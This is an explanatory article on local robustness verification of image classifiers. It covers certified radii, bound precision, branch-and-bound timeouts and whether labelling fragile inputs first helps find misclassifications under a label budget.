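# Local Robustness Verification and Neural Network Testing: Do Fragile Inputs Reveal More Failures?

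## What verification proves and what testing checks

Local robustness verification is a branch of formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove properties of programs. Its aim is to prove that a neural network's prediction stays the same under every small change to one given input. Neural network testing checks whether predictions are right, so a tester needs the correct answer for each input, which a person usually has to supply.

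If the inputs whose predictions flip easily are also the ones the network gets wrong, robustness measurements from verification could help testers choose which inputs to label when they can't label them all. Whether this is true has to be tested by experiment, but people in verification and testing use words like "robust" and "correct" loosely, so these terms need to be defined first.

### A classifier and its outputs

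A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. The standard small example is MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. The network receives each image as a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For an input x, the network computes a score fᵢ(x), called a logit, for each class i. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit, written argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x).

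The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). People treat these numbers as probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with a softmax value of 90% are right 90% of the time.

Imagine a network that classifies images as 7, 1 or 9 and gives one image logits of 5.0, 3.0 and 0.5, respectively. The softmax probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 1%. The margin, which is the logit of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up, is 2.0.

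The decision boundary is the set of points at which the network switches from one predicted label to another. The margin is zero there, but a large margin does not necessarily mean that an image is far from the boundary. Doubling every logit would raise the margin in the example to 4.0 and the top probability to 98% without changing any image's label or moving the boundary. The margin is a difference between outputs, so it does not measure an image's distance from the boundary, which is a distance between inputs and takes a different method and far more computation to find.

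### Local robustness and the robustness radius

Fix an input x and a distance ε. The network is locally robust at x for that ε if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x).

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) gives the definition in this form, as does most of the literature. A counterexample is an x′ inside the region whose predicted label differs from that of x.

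The double bars stand for a distance, which can be measured in different ways. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With ε = 0.03 in L-infinity, all 784 pixels of an MNIST image can change at once, each by up to 0.03, or roughly 8 of the 255 grey levels. If every pixel changes by the full amount, the image looks slightly hazy and the L2 distance is √784 × 0.03 = 0.84. Brightening a single black pixel to 0.84 adds a bright dot and gives the same L2 distance, but the L-infinity distance is then also 0.84, which is 28 times the limit. Most verification work uses L-infinity, and a radius in one distance cannot be compared directly with a radius in the other.

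Whether a verifier proves an image robust depends heavily on the distance ε, so calling an image "robust" means little without giving ε. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on about 1,000 MNIST images and a small network with two hidden layers in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. At ε = 0.03, the verifier proved robustness for 294 images and found counterexamples for 695. At ε = 0.05, it proved robustness for 96 and found counterexamples for 881.

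The robustness radius removes the dependence on a chosen ε. It is the largest distance within which the predicted label does not change:

R(x) = max { ε : the network is locally robust at x for ε }.

*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines it this way and notes that other authors call the same quantity "minimal distortion" when viewing it from the attacker's side. Geometrically, it is the distance from x to the nearest point on the decision boundary.

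### No true label in the definition

These formulas don't include the true label of x, though authors sometimes imply otherwise in prose. *DualApp* (2022), a paper on tighter verification bounds, introduces robustness as the ability to classify an input correctly despite manipulation, but its formal definition only requires the predicted label to stay the same.

The difference matters for testing because a network can be locally robust at an image it misclassifies. Suppose the network labels a handwritten 7 as a 1 and gives the same label to every image within 0.05 of it. A verifier can prove that robustness, even though all of these labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore compute radii for misclassified images as well as correctly classified ones, since the computation needs only the network and the input.

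Some verification tasks do include the correct label in the property to be proved. In one benchmark from the field's annual competition, a sentence classifier must assign the "positive" class to every point in a region around a sentence known to be positive (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Papers on robust training also report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies both correctly and provably robustly. One of the competition's networks, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, has an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at ε = 2/255. Computing either figure requires test inputs that are already labelled.

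High accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Le and Cao trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, stopping each at 99.4% test accuracy. At ε = 0.007, the verifier proved robustness for an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the networks.

### Proofs from below, attacks from above

The verification question is equivalent to a minimisation problem. Let y be the predicted label at x. The problem is to find the smallest value of f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) over all x′ in the region and all other classes j. If that minimum is positive, y has the highest score throughout the region and the network is locally robust. *FocusBranch* (2026), which describes a verifier for changes to a handful of pixels, uses this formulation.

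Finding the exact minimum is hard. Most networks in this literature consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit therefore has two phases, on and off, and the number of possible combinations doubles with every unit whose phase can vary within the region.

An incomplete verifier avoids the combinations by computing a lower bound on the true minimum. A positive bound completes the proof. If the bound is zero or negative, the verifier returns "unknown", because the true minimum might still be positive.

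A complete verifier splits the problem into cases until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. The usual method, branch and bound, fixes one ReLU unit as on and then as off, computes a bound for each case, and splits again wherever the bound is inconclusive. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports an early success with a related exact method. For one MNIST classifier and an L-infinity distance of 0.1, the method found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust.

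A complete verifier is guaranteed to answer every query only if it has unlimited time, though. Before the 2026 competition, one of its organisers ran 60,000 queries with α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained with the aim of making them provably robust. After 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 queries had no answer, and the unanswered share ranged from 1.32% to 14.33% across the networks. A timeout is not evidence that the network is robust or that a counterexample exists, and closeness to the decision boundary is only one possible cause.

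An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly and on purpose to make the prediction wrong, and an adversarial attack is a procedure for finding one. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image a little in the direction that shrinks the margin, and moves it back whenever it leaves the allowed region. Anyone can check a successful attack by running the network on the changed image. A failed attack does not prove the network robust, since a better attack might have succeeded. Because attacks take little compute, verification tools commonly try one first. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, runs PGD, then an incomplete verifier, and returns "unknown" if neither gives an answer.

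A proof at distance ε shows that the radius is at least ε, which is called a certified radius. A counterexample at distance d shows that the radius is less than d, so the true value lies between the two. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) closed this gap by constructing adversarial examples and proving that no closer ones exist. They used these exact distances to show that adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) had increased the distortion an attacker needs by a factor of 4.2, a result that doesn't depend on how good the attack is.

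Some published "lower bounds" are estimates rather than proofs. CLEVER, a widely used score from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), is based on a valid mathematical bound, but that bound depends on how steeply the outputs can change near x, which the method estimates from random samples. *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) says the resulting estimate of the lower bound is often incorrect.

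### From yes-or-no answers to a radius

A verifier checks one ε at a time, so finding a radius takes a search. Binary search works because a proof at 0.08 covers every smaller distance, and a counterexample within 0.08 also lies within every larger one.

Liu and colleagues start with the interval from 0 to 0.256, query the midpoint, and move one end according to the answer. They stop when the ends are less than 0.001 apart. The following example shows this search with a complete verifier and an invented image whose true radius is 0.0834.

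| Query | ε | Answer | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.128 | counterexample | 0 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.064 | proof | 0.064 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.096 | counterexample | 0.064 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.080 | proof | 0.080 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.088 | counterexample | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| 6 | 0.084 | counterexample | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| 7 | 0.082 | proof | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| 8 | 0.083 | proof | 0.083 | 0.084 |
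| 9 | 0.0835 | counterexample | 0.083 | 0.0835 |

The search returns 0.083. With an incomplete verifier, the same procedure lowers the upper end after every "unknown", so only the lower end is still a bound on the true radius. How far the certified radius falls below the exact one varies. On a small MNIST network with about 100 neurons, Liu and colleagues found that the nonzero certified radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. They could not make the comparison for a larger convolutional network because several days of computation did not produce the exact values.

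Timeouts are the other complication. When a query times out, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, leave both ends of the interval where they are and try a different ε. They tested 1,000 MNIST images on a fully connected network, with the same precision of 0.001. Within the time limit, their baseline determined the radius for 160 images, and their improved method, which reuses work from earlier queries, determined it for 185. Even on MNIST, more than four images in five were left with an interval wider than the target precision with either method.

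### Testing under a label budget

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), defines a test error as a deviation between the model's output and the expected output for a given input. Determining the expected output takes the most work. A camera or hospital scanner can collect many unlabelled images with little effort, but someone with the right knowledge has to label each one.

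Researchers have responded with several kinds of tool. Coverage measures, such as neuron coverage, record how much of a network's range of internal activity a set of inputs exercises. They need no labels, but they don't show whether any single prediction is correct. Test generation makes new inputs, typically by repeatedly altering existing ones to try to provoke an error. Test selection picks the inputs most worth labelling from an existing pool. Some authors distinguish selection, which picks a subset, from prioritization, which ranks the whole pool, but *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) points out that taking the top of a ranking turns prioritization into selection.

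Most studies fix the label budget, the number of labels a tester can obtain, in advance. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each label a cost c and each discovered fault a value v, and stops labelling once the estimated rate of discovery drops below c/v. If a fault is worth twenty times the cost of a label, the tester stops when fewer than one label in twenty is expected to reveal a fault. In the paper's experiments, this rule found 65–84% of the faults using 9–31% of the label budget, which is only possible if the ordering puts many of the faults early.

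Suppose a tester has 10,000 unlabelled inputs and can afford to label 200 of them, and the network misclassifies 5% of the pool, or 500 inputs. A random choice of 200 would reveal about 10 of these errors and give a fair estimate of the network's accuracy, which a targeted choice does not. A perfect choice would reveal 200 errors. To be useful for finding errors, a selection method must reveal more than a random choice would, using only what the tester can compute before seeing any labels.

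The robustness radius can guide the choice of which inputs to label, since computing it needs no label, and labeling the most fragile inputs first is a natural rule to try. But the radius takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues report an average of 11 seconds per complete query on their 100-neuron network. At nine queries an image, 10,000 images would take more than eleven days on their desktop machine. Their incomplete verifier, at under a second per query, would need about a day. Testers compute most of the rival scores from softmax probabilities, which require only one run of the network on each image.

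## Three meanings of "failure"

Whether labelling the most fragile inputs first finds more failures depends on what "failure" means. Papers on verification and testing use the word for misclassifications, for changes in the predicted label near an input, and for the faults that cause errors. The claim is true almost by definition for nearby label changes, but it needs evidence for misclassifications and faults.

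### Misclassifications, nearby label changes and faults

A misclassification is a prediction that differs from the true label. Robustness papers often count instead the correctly classified inputs for which the predicted label changes somewhere within a distance ε. In *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, Downing and Bultan (2025) sample points at a fixed L2 distance from images with known labels and count every point where the prediction changes. They call each such point a fault, a word software engineers usually use for the cause of an error.

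In the engineers' sense, one fault can produce many misclassifications. Suppose a training set contains almost no 7s with a bar through the stem, and the network misreads all 60 barred 7s in the test pool. The tester has one fault to repair, which caused all 60 misclassifications.

Suppose the earlier tester, who has 10,000 inputs, 500 of them misclassified, and can label 200 of them, picks the 200 with the smallest radii, all below 0.01. If a failure is a label change within 0.01, every correctly classified input among the 200 is a failure by the definition of the radius, and no experiment is needed to show it. If a failure is a misclassification, the definition doesn't determine how many failures the 200 labels will reveal. There might be 10, the expected number for a random choice, or 100, or none.

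If the tester wants distinct faults, variety matters as well. Inputs near the same stretch of decision boundary can fill the top of a ranking by radius, and 100 errors with two causes may be less useful than 10 errors with eight causes. Researchers can't observe the cause of an error directly, so they need some rule for grouping errors. Downing and Bultan count the distinct pairs of expected and predicted class, of which a network for cats, dogs and rabbits has six. Twenty cats mistaken for dogs add only one pair to this count. The count is a crude measure of variety because two unrelated faults can both make the network mistake cats for dogs.

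### Right or wrong, robust or fragile

A network can be robust at an image it misclassifies, so an input can fall into any of four groups. The digits below are invented examples that use ε = 0.05.

| | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | A clearly written 7. The network outputs 7 for it and for every image within 0.05. | A 7 with a short top stroke. The network outputs 7, but 1 for a slightly hazier copy. |
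| **Wrong** | A 7 with a bar through its stem. The network outputs 2 for it and for every image within 0.05. | An untidy 4. The network outputs 9, but 4 for a slightly hazier copy. |

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier "astute" at an input if it outputs the true label at every point within ε of that input. These inputs make up the top-left cell, and certified accuracy is a lower bound on their share.

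Selecting by radius picks inputs from the right-hand column, but a tester looking for misclassifications wants inputs from the bottom row. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 inputs are fragile. If 300 of the 500 errors are among them, the error rate in the fragile column is 15%, and labeling 200 fragile inputs at random finds about 30 errors, compared with about 10 for a random sample of the whole pool. If only 100 of the errors are fragile, the rate is 5%, the same as in the whole pool, so choosing fragile inputs doesn't help find errors.

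In both cases, a tester who labels the pool from smallest radius to largest reaches the errors in the wrong-and-robust cell only after labeling every fragile input, which few labeling budgets allow.

A network can have many errors of this kind. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) builds intuition with the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to everything. A network that always outputs 7 is perfectly robust at every image and wrong about every digit that isn't a 7. Ranking its inputs by radius is useless because they all have the same radius.

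Their more realistic example is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. This makes it very robust in L-infinity, since most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and a small change rarely pushes one across the threshold. But rounding can turn a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person into the same black-and-white image. The classifier then has to give both the same label, so it is wrong about at least one.

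Ordinary test sets also contain inputs that are misclassified but robust. On one of Liu and colleagues' MNIST networks, a quarter of the misclassified images had certified radii above 0.01, while only 3% of the correctly classified images had radii below that threshold.

### What one label settles

A proof of robustness can extend what a tester learns from a label. Call the set of all points within ε of x the ball around x. The argument has three premises:

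1. The network predicts the same label at every point in the ball. A verifier can prove this.
2. Every point in the ball has the same true label. This is an assumption about the task, and no verifier checks it.
3. A person looks at x and gives its true label.

The network is right at every point in the ball if the person's label matches the prediction, and wrong at every point otherwise.

The proof alone shows that the network is either right on the whole ball or wrong on all of it, and the tester needs the label to know which. Without the proof, the label shows only whether the network is right on x. In the table's example of a 7 with a bar through its stem, the network is wrong, so one label shows that it also misreads every slightly hazier or noisier copy of that image.

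The ball contains an enormous number of images, but probably no others from the tester's pool. Two people's 7s almost always differ at some pixel by nearly the full range from black to white, because one has ink where the other has blank paper. Their L-infinity distance is therefore close to 1, far more than the ball's radius of 0.05. With a proof, the tester doesn't need to label altered copies of an image within the ball, but still needs to label other people's handwriting.

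Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a related argument to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong in use. They estimate the proportion of points in each region that the network gets wrong, and take into account how often the system will receive inputs of each kind. They don't require a proof that a region contains no errors, which they consider unrealistic for most applications. They use the distances between classes to limit the size of each region, so that they can say what the right answer is throughout it. Their method therefore also depends on the second premise.

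Conversely, if the network gives different predictions for two inputs, x and z, that are a distance d apart, then neither has a robustness radius above d, because each is a counterexample for the other.

Running the network once more, on the midpoint between x and z, tightens the bound. The midpoint is d/2 from each input, and its predicted label can't match both of theirs. Whichever input has a different predicted label from the midpoint has a radius of at most d/2.

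A misclassified image has to be fragile if a correctly classified image of the same digit is nearby. For example, if a misclassified 7 lies within 0.02 of a correctly classified 7, the two have different predictions, so neither radius is above 0.02.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

The second premise fails if a small change can turn an image of one thing into an image of another. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε\*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If a verifier proves robustness at a distance of ε\*(x) or more, the network makes the same prediction for every image in the ball, but those images don't all have the same true label, so the network must be wrong about some of them.

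An invariance-based adversarial example is an image altered so that its true label changes but the model's prediction doesn't. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using a network that can run backwards. The network turns an image into its logits plus many other numbers that play no part in the prediction. They combined the logits from one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first, both on MNIST and on the much larger photographs of ImageNet. They didn't limit the size of the change, so this doesn't show that the premise fails in a small ball.

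The 2018 paper also points out that the same wrong input can count as either kind of adversarial example, depending on where the search for it began. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues illustrates this with a synthetic task in which a classifier must identify which of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point is on. The classifier measures the distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it still scores nearly 100% on ordinary test points.

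The classifier misclassifies points on the outer sphere as inner points when too much of their length is in the coordinates it ignores. An attacker can find such an error by starting from a correctly classified outer point and moving along the outer sphere until the prediction changes. The attacker can also start from an inner point and increase the magnitude of the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, which produces an error without changing the prediction. A search for changed predictions that stays on the inner sphere finds no errors.

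Tramèr and colleagues tested how small a change to an image can be and still make people see a different digit. For each of 100 MNIST test images, their program found an image of a different digit, rotated and shifted it to line up with the original, and moved the original's pixels towards it as far as an L-infinity limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

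| Limit on each pixel's change | Success, automatic | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images at that limit, it output the original digit for 96% but agreed with the human labelers on only 63%. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof behind the 87% is valid, but it uses the original image's label for every image in the ball, and that label is wrong for many of them.

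These limits are large. A change of 0.4 can turn black into mid-grey, and Tramèr and colleagues didn't test people on L-infinity changes below 0.3. Their figures therefore aren't evidence against the premise at the radii of 0.03 or 0.05 used in the MNIST verification experiments described earlier.

Training for robustness seems to make this kind of error more common. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a small MNIST network and tested it on the hand-altered images from the 2020 study. Adversarial training at 0.3 raised accuracy under ordinary attack from 0% to 88.9% but lowered accuracy on the hand-altered images from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds of adversarial example at once reduced the trade-off, with accuracy of 79.0% under ordinary attack and 71.0% on the hand-altered images.

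They also found that a program can't reliably label altered images. They had ten people label 500 automatically altered images and compared two ways of retraining the ordinary network on such images. Retraining with the people's labels lowered accuracy on the normal test set from 99.9% to 95.0%, while retraining with labels from the earlier study's algorithm lowered it to 7.9%. Checking the second premise therefore also takes human labels, which the tester is short of.

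An easier check is to measure how far apart differently labelled images are in existing data, as Yang and colleagues did for four image datasets. In MNIST, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.737 apart in L-infinity, and in CIFAR-10 they are 0.212 apart, about seven times the usual ε of 0.031. The other two datasets gave similar results once the researchers excluded a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

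This is reassuring about the images in the datasets, but it doesn't establish the premise for every point in a ball. Two MNIST balls of radius 0.3 around differently labelled training images can't overlap, since their centres are at least 0.737 apart. Yet people saw a different digit in about a fifth of the images that Tramèr and colleagues' program altered by 0.3. The altered images don't occur in MNIST's collection of tidy, centred digits. Yang and colleagues say that their measurements do not determine the full distribution of images.

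*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against the premise at a standard radius. The researchers attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, and it misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify those 2,629 images. The researchers judged 727 of them invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same label as the network.

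For those images, the network's prediction changed because the picture had changed. A count of nearby label changes would include each one as a failure, even though the network's new label matches what most of the raters saw. The size of the effect is uncertain because only three people rated the images, all from the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misread some of the unaltered ones too.

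Downing and Bultan try to avoid such false alarms by discarding any sampled point that lies in the balls of two differently labelled images. But these balls almost never overlap at the L-infinity radii Yang and colleagues list, so the filter would miss most of the images that fooled both people and the network.

Outside image classification, the premise that similar inputs share a label can fail without anyone altering an input. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examines 13 datasets and finds that five contain examples with very similar features but different labels, mostly where the original features have been replaced with yes-or-no values. In the worst case, eliminating such pairs would require removing 32% of the examples. In such data, an input's label may not indicate the correct label for similar inputs.

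## Why an input can be hard to verify without being close to a boundary

The time a complete verifier takes on an image depends on how precisely it can bound the network's outputs, as well as on how close the image is to a decision boundary. The bounds can be poor even when no boundary is nearby, so a tester who runs the verifier on unlabelled images can't infer from a slow query alone that an image is close to a boundary.

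Four measurements are easy to confuse:

| Measurement | What affects it |
|---|---|
| Robustness radius | The network, the image and the choice of distance |
| Certified radius | All of the above, plus the verifier and its time limit |
| Running time of a query | The network, the image, ε, the verifier and the machine |
| Timeout | Everything that affects running time, plus the time limit |

Only the robustness radius gives the distance to the boundary. An image can have a small certified radius, a long running time or a timeout because of the verifier or the machine.

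### How bounds lose precision

A verifier can't run the network on every image in a ball, so it works with ranges. The simplest method, interval propagation, starts with the range of each pixel and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. These ranges contain every value that can occur, but they are often much too wide.

*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. The input x lies between 1 and 3, and y between 2 and 4. The first unit computes 2x + y, which lies between 4 and 10, and the second computes x + 2y, which lies between 5 and 11. The output is the second unit's value minus the first's, so interval arithmetic bounds it between 5 − 10 = −5 and 11 − 4 = 7. But the output can't reach −5, because x would have to be 3 in the first unit and 1 in the second. A verifier that carries the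 formulas forward computes the output as y − x, which lies between −1 and 3.

The formulas stay exact here because both units are always positive, so their ReLUs change nothing. A ReLU unit is undecided if its input z can be either negative or positive within the ball. No single straight line describes such a unit, so the verifier encloses it between two lines. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the lines are

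az ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the verifier can choose any slope a from 0 to 1.

The upper line is furthest from the true value at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). The gap is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1, but less than 0.01 for a range from −0.01 to 1. The approximation therefore loses the most precision at undecided units whose input range extends well to both sides of zero. Raising ε widens the ranges, which makes more units undecided and increases the gap at each one.

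These errors can produce a small certified radius where there is no boundary at all. Take a network with one input x and two ReLU units that both receive 2x, and let the margin be

m(x) = 1 + relu(2x) − relu(2x).

The two ReLU terms cancel, so the margin is always 1 and the radius at x = 0 is unlimited. The cancellation is easy to see here, but in a trained network the units would be similar rather than identical, and thousands of other terms would obscure it.

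When x is within ε of zero, 2x lies between −2ε and 2ε, and each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2ε. Interval propagation combines the lowest output of one ReLU with the highest output of the other and gets m ≥ 1 − 2ε. This bound is positive only for ε below 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5.

With straight lines, the subtracted ReLU is at most x + ε and the added one is at least 2ax. Together they give

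m ≥ 1 + 2ax − x − ε.

If a = ½, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1 − ε, which gives a certified radius of 1. If a is 0 or 1, a term x or −x remains, and its worst value lowers the bound by another ε, to 1 − 2ε. This is the same bound that intervals give.

Splitting on the sign of x gives the exact answer. Both units output 2x when x is positive and 0 when x is negative, and the margin is 1 in both cases. The same input therefore has a certified radius of 0.5, 1 or infinity, depending on the method.

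### How splitting takes time

A branch-and-bound verifier splits the problem into a tree, with a branch for each combination of units fixed as on or off. To prove robustness, it has to rule out counterexamples in every branch, but it can refute robustness by finding a single counterexample.

A version of the example network with 20 inputs instead of one, each with its own pair of ReLU units that cancel, shows how quickly the tree can grow. The margin is still always 1. With the best slope, each input that the verifier hasn't split on lowers the bound by ε, so after k splits the bound is 1 − (20 − k)ε.

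| ε | Splits needed on each branch | Cases to close |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 2,048 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 524,288 |

A verifier with time for 10,000 cases would prove robustness at 0.1 and time out at 0.2, although there is no boundary at any distance.

Practical verifiers often do better than this because they choose their splits carefully and use tighter bounds where they can. The worst case remains, though, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the complexity of verification as exponential in the number of undecided units.

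### Are queries hardest near the true radius?

For one image, the hardest queries are plausibly those with ε close to the radius. When ε is well below the radius, the smallest margin in the ball is far above zero, so even loose bounds prove robustness. When ε is well above it, the ball contains many counterexamples and an attack soon finds one. Just below the radius, the smallest margin is barely positive, so the bounds have to be almost exact. Just above it, counterexamples exist but are rare.

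The 20-input network shows where this argument can fail, because it has no finite radius but its queries keep getting harder as ε grows. In general, the hard queries lie between the largest ε at which fast bounds can prove robustness and the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds. The true radius is in that range, which may be wide.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, say that most of the timeouts that left their radii uncertain occurred near the transition from proofs to counterexamples. But they don't report running times for different values of ε, and their measure can't show whether queries near the transition are harder. It counts an unanswered query only if it falls between the largest ε at which the verifier proved robustness and the smallest at which it found a counterexample. A timeout at 0.03, for example, doesn't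 count if the verifier later proves robustness at 0.05. The timeouts that count therefore always fall in the interval that contains the radius.

Guo, Wan and colleagues measured running times at several distances, using DeepZ, an incomplete verifier, on 100 MNIST images and a convolutional network with 3,604 ReLU units. They also tried a faster check before running DeepZ. An image is robust if the network gives none of the nine other labels to any input in the ball around it, so they treated each label as a separate problem and used quick bounds to rule out labels that no input in the ball could receive. They then ran DeepZ on the remaining labels, starting with the one most likely to yield a counterexample.

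The table gives ε as a multiple of the smallest distance tested, and time as a multiple of what DeepZ alone took at that distance.

| ε | DeepZ alone | With the quick check | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 100 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.07 | 99 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 0.20 | 95 |
| 15 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 89 |
| 25 | 1.49 | 1.53 | 29 |
| 35 | 3.19 | 3.23 | 0 |

The quick check supports half of the argument, since queries at small distances took very little time. But the times don't peak and keep rising after DeepZ stops proving anything. This is expected of a tool designed for proofs, which doesn't run faster when counterexamples are common. Testing the other half would require timings from a complete verifier that attacks first, with many values of ε for each image.

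The method's ordering of labels also shows that the runner-up isn't always the most likely label for a counterexample. In one example, a network gives an image of a 7 a 15% probability of being a 3 and a 6% probability of being a 9. The method ranks 3 first at a small distance, but 9 first at a larger distance.

Even if queries are hardest when ε is close to an image's robustness radius, ranking images by running time would be a poor way to find the most fragile ones. Suppose a tester runs every query at ε = 0.05. An image with a radius of 0.005 has counterexamples throughout most of the allowed range, so an attack will probably find one within seconds. An image with a radius of 0.049 might take an hour. A ranking from slowest to fastest would therefore start with images whose radii are near 0.05 and place the most fragile images near the end.

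### How radii vary across images and networks

Bosman and colleagues used a complete verifier to study radii for 12 fully connected MNIST networks, all with ordinary training. They started with the first 100 training images and first 100 test images, and for each network kept only those it classified correctly. This left 1,147 training cases and 1,154 test cases. They searched values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002 and allowed one hour of processor time per query.

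In 2.6% of cases, unanswered queries left an interval wider than the step size. In the rest, the search located the radius to within 0.002. The distances below are the lower ends of these intervals, so they are certified radii.

The mean certified radius on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 across the networks. Radii also varied widely within a network. For a nine-layer network with 200 units per layer, the radii of 400 training images had a mean of 0.067 and a standard deviation of 0.033. Every network had at least one test image with a certified radius of 0.011 or less.

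Comparing networks at a single ε can therefore be misleading. On training images at ε = 0.012, one network was robust on all of its correctly classified images and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test didn't reject the hypothesis that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii form a bell curve. Most radii in such a distribution are fairly small and a few are much larger. Liu and colleagues earlier reported that the approximate radii of some networks looked normally distributed.

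The evidence for the log-normal shape is modest. With 100 images, the test can miss moderate departures from it. When Bosman and colleagues used 400 images for five of the networks, the test rejected the log-normal shape. They attribute the rejection to the test being too strict for large samples of rounded values, but it could also mean that the log-normal curve is only an approximation. They found no significant difference between the radii of training images and test images, so a tester can estimate the overall distribution from either.

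For choosing individual images, it is more useful to know how far networks agree about which ones are fragile. The researchers measured this agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They included only images that both networks classified correctly.

| Images | Average over pairs of networks | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
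|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Test | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Some images tend to be fragile for many networks, but the tendency is weaker on test images, the ones a tester cares about. For one pair of networks, the correlation fell from 0.74 on training images to 0.27 on test images. A tester who has computed radii for one network can't assume the same images will be the most fragile for its replacement.

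### Larger radii can take longer to verify

Bosman and colleagues often found that verification was slower after training that moves the boundary away from the images. If hard queries came mainly from images close to a boundary, such training should have made verification faster. They retrained two of the fully connected networks with adversarial examples, and also examined convolutional networks that other researchers had trained in several ways.

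The table gives the results for one MNIST network of each kind. FGSM and PGD are adversarial training with a one-step and a many-step attack, respectively. During training, DiffAI computes an approximate range of outputs for the whole ball and penalises the network based on that range.

| Network and training | Mean certified radius, test images | Timeouts | Hours per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary | 0.031 | 3 | 1.1 |
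| Fully connected, FGSM | 0.174 | 209 | 5.4 |
| Fully connected, PGD | 0.268 | 178 | 4.7 |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.138 | 484 | 2.7 |
| Convolutional, DiffAI | 0.149 | 156 | 0.8 |
| Convolutional, PGD | 0.159 | 1,884 | 10.1 |

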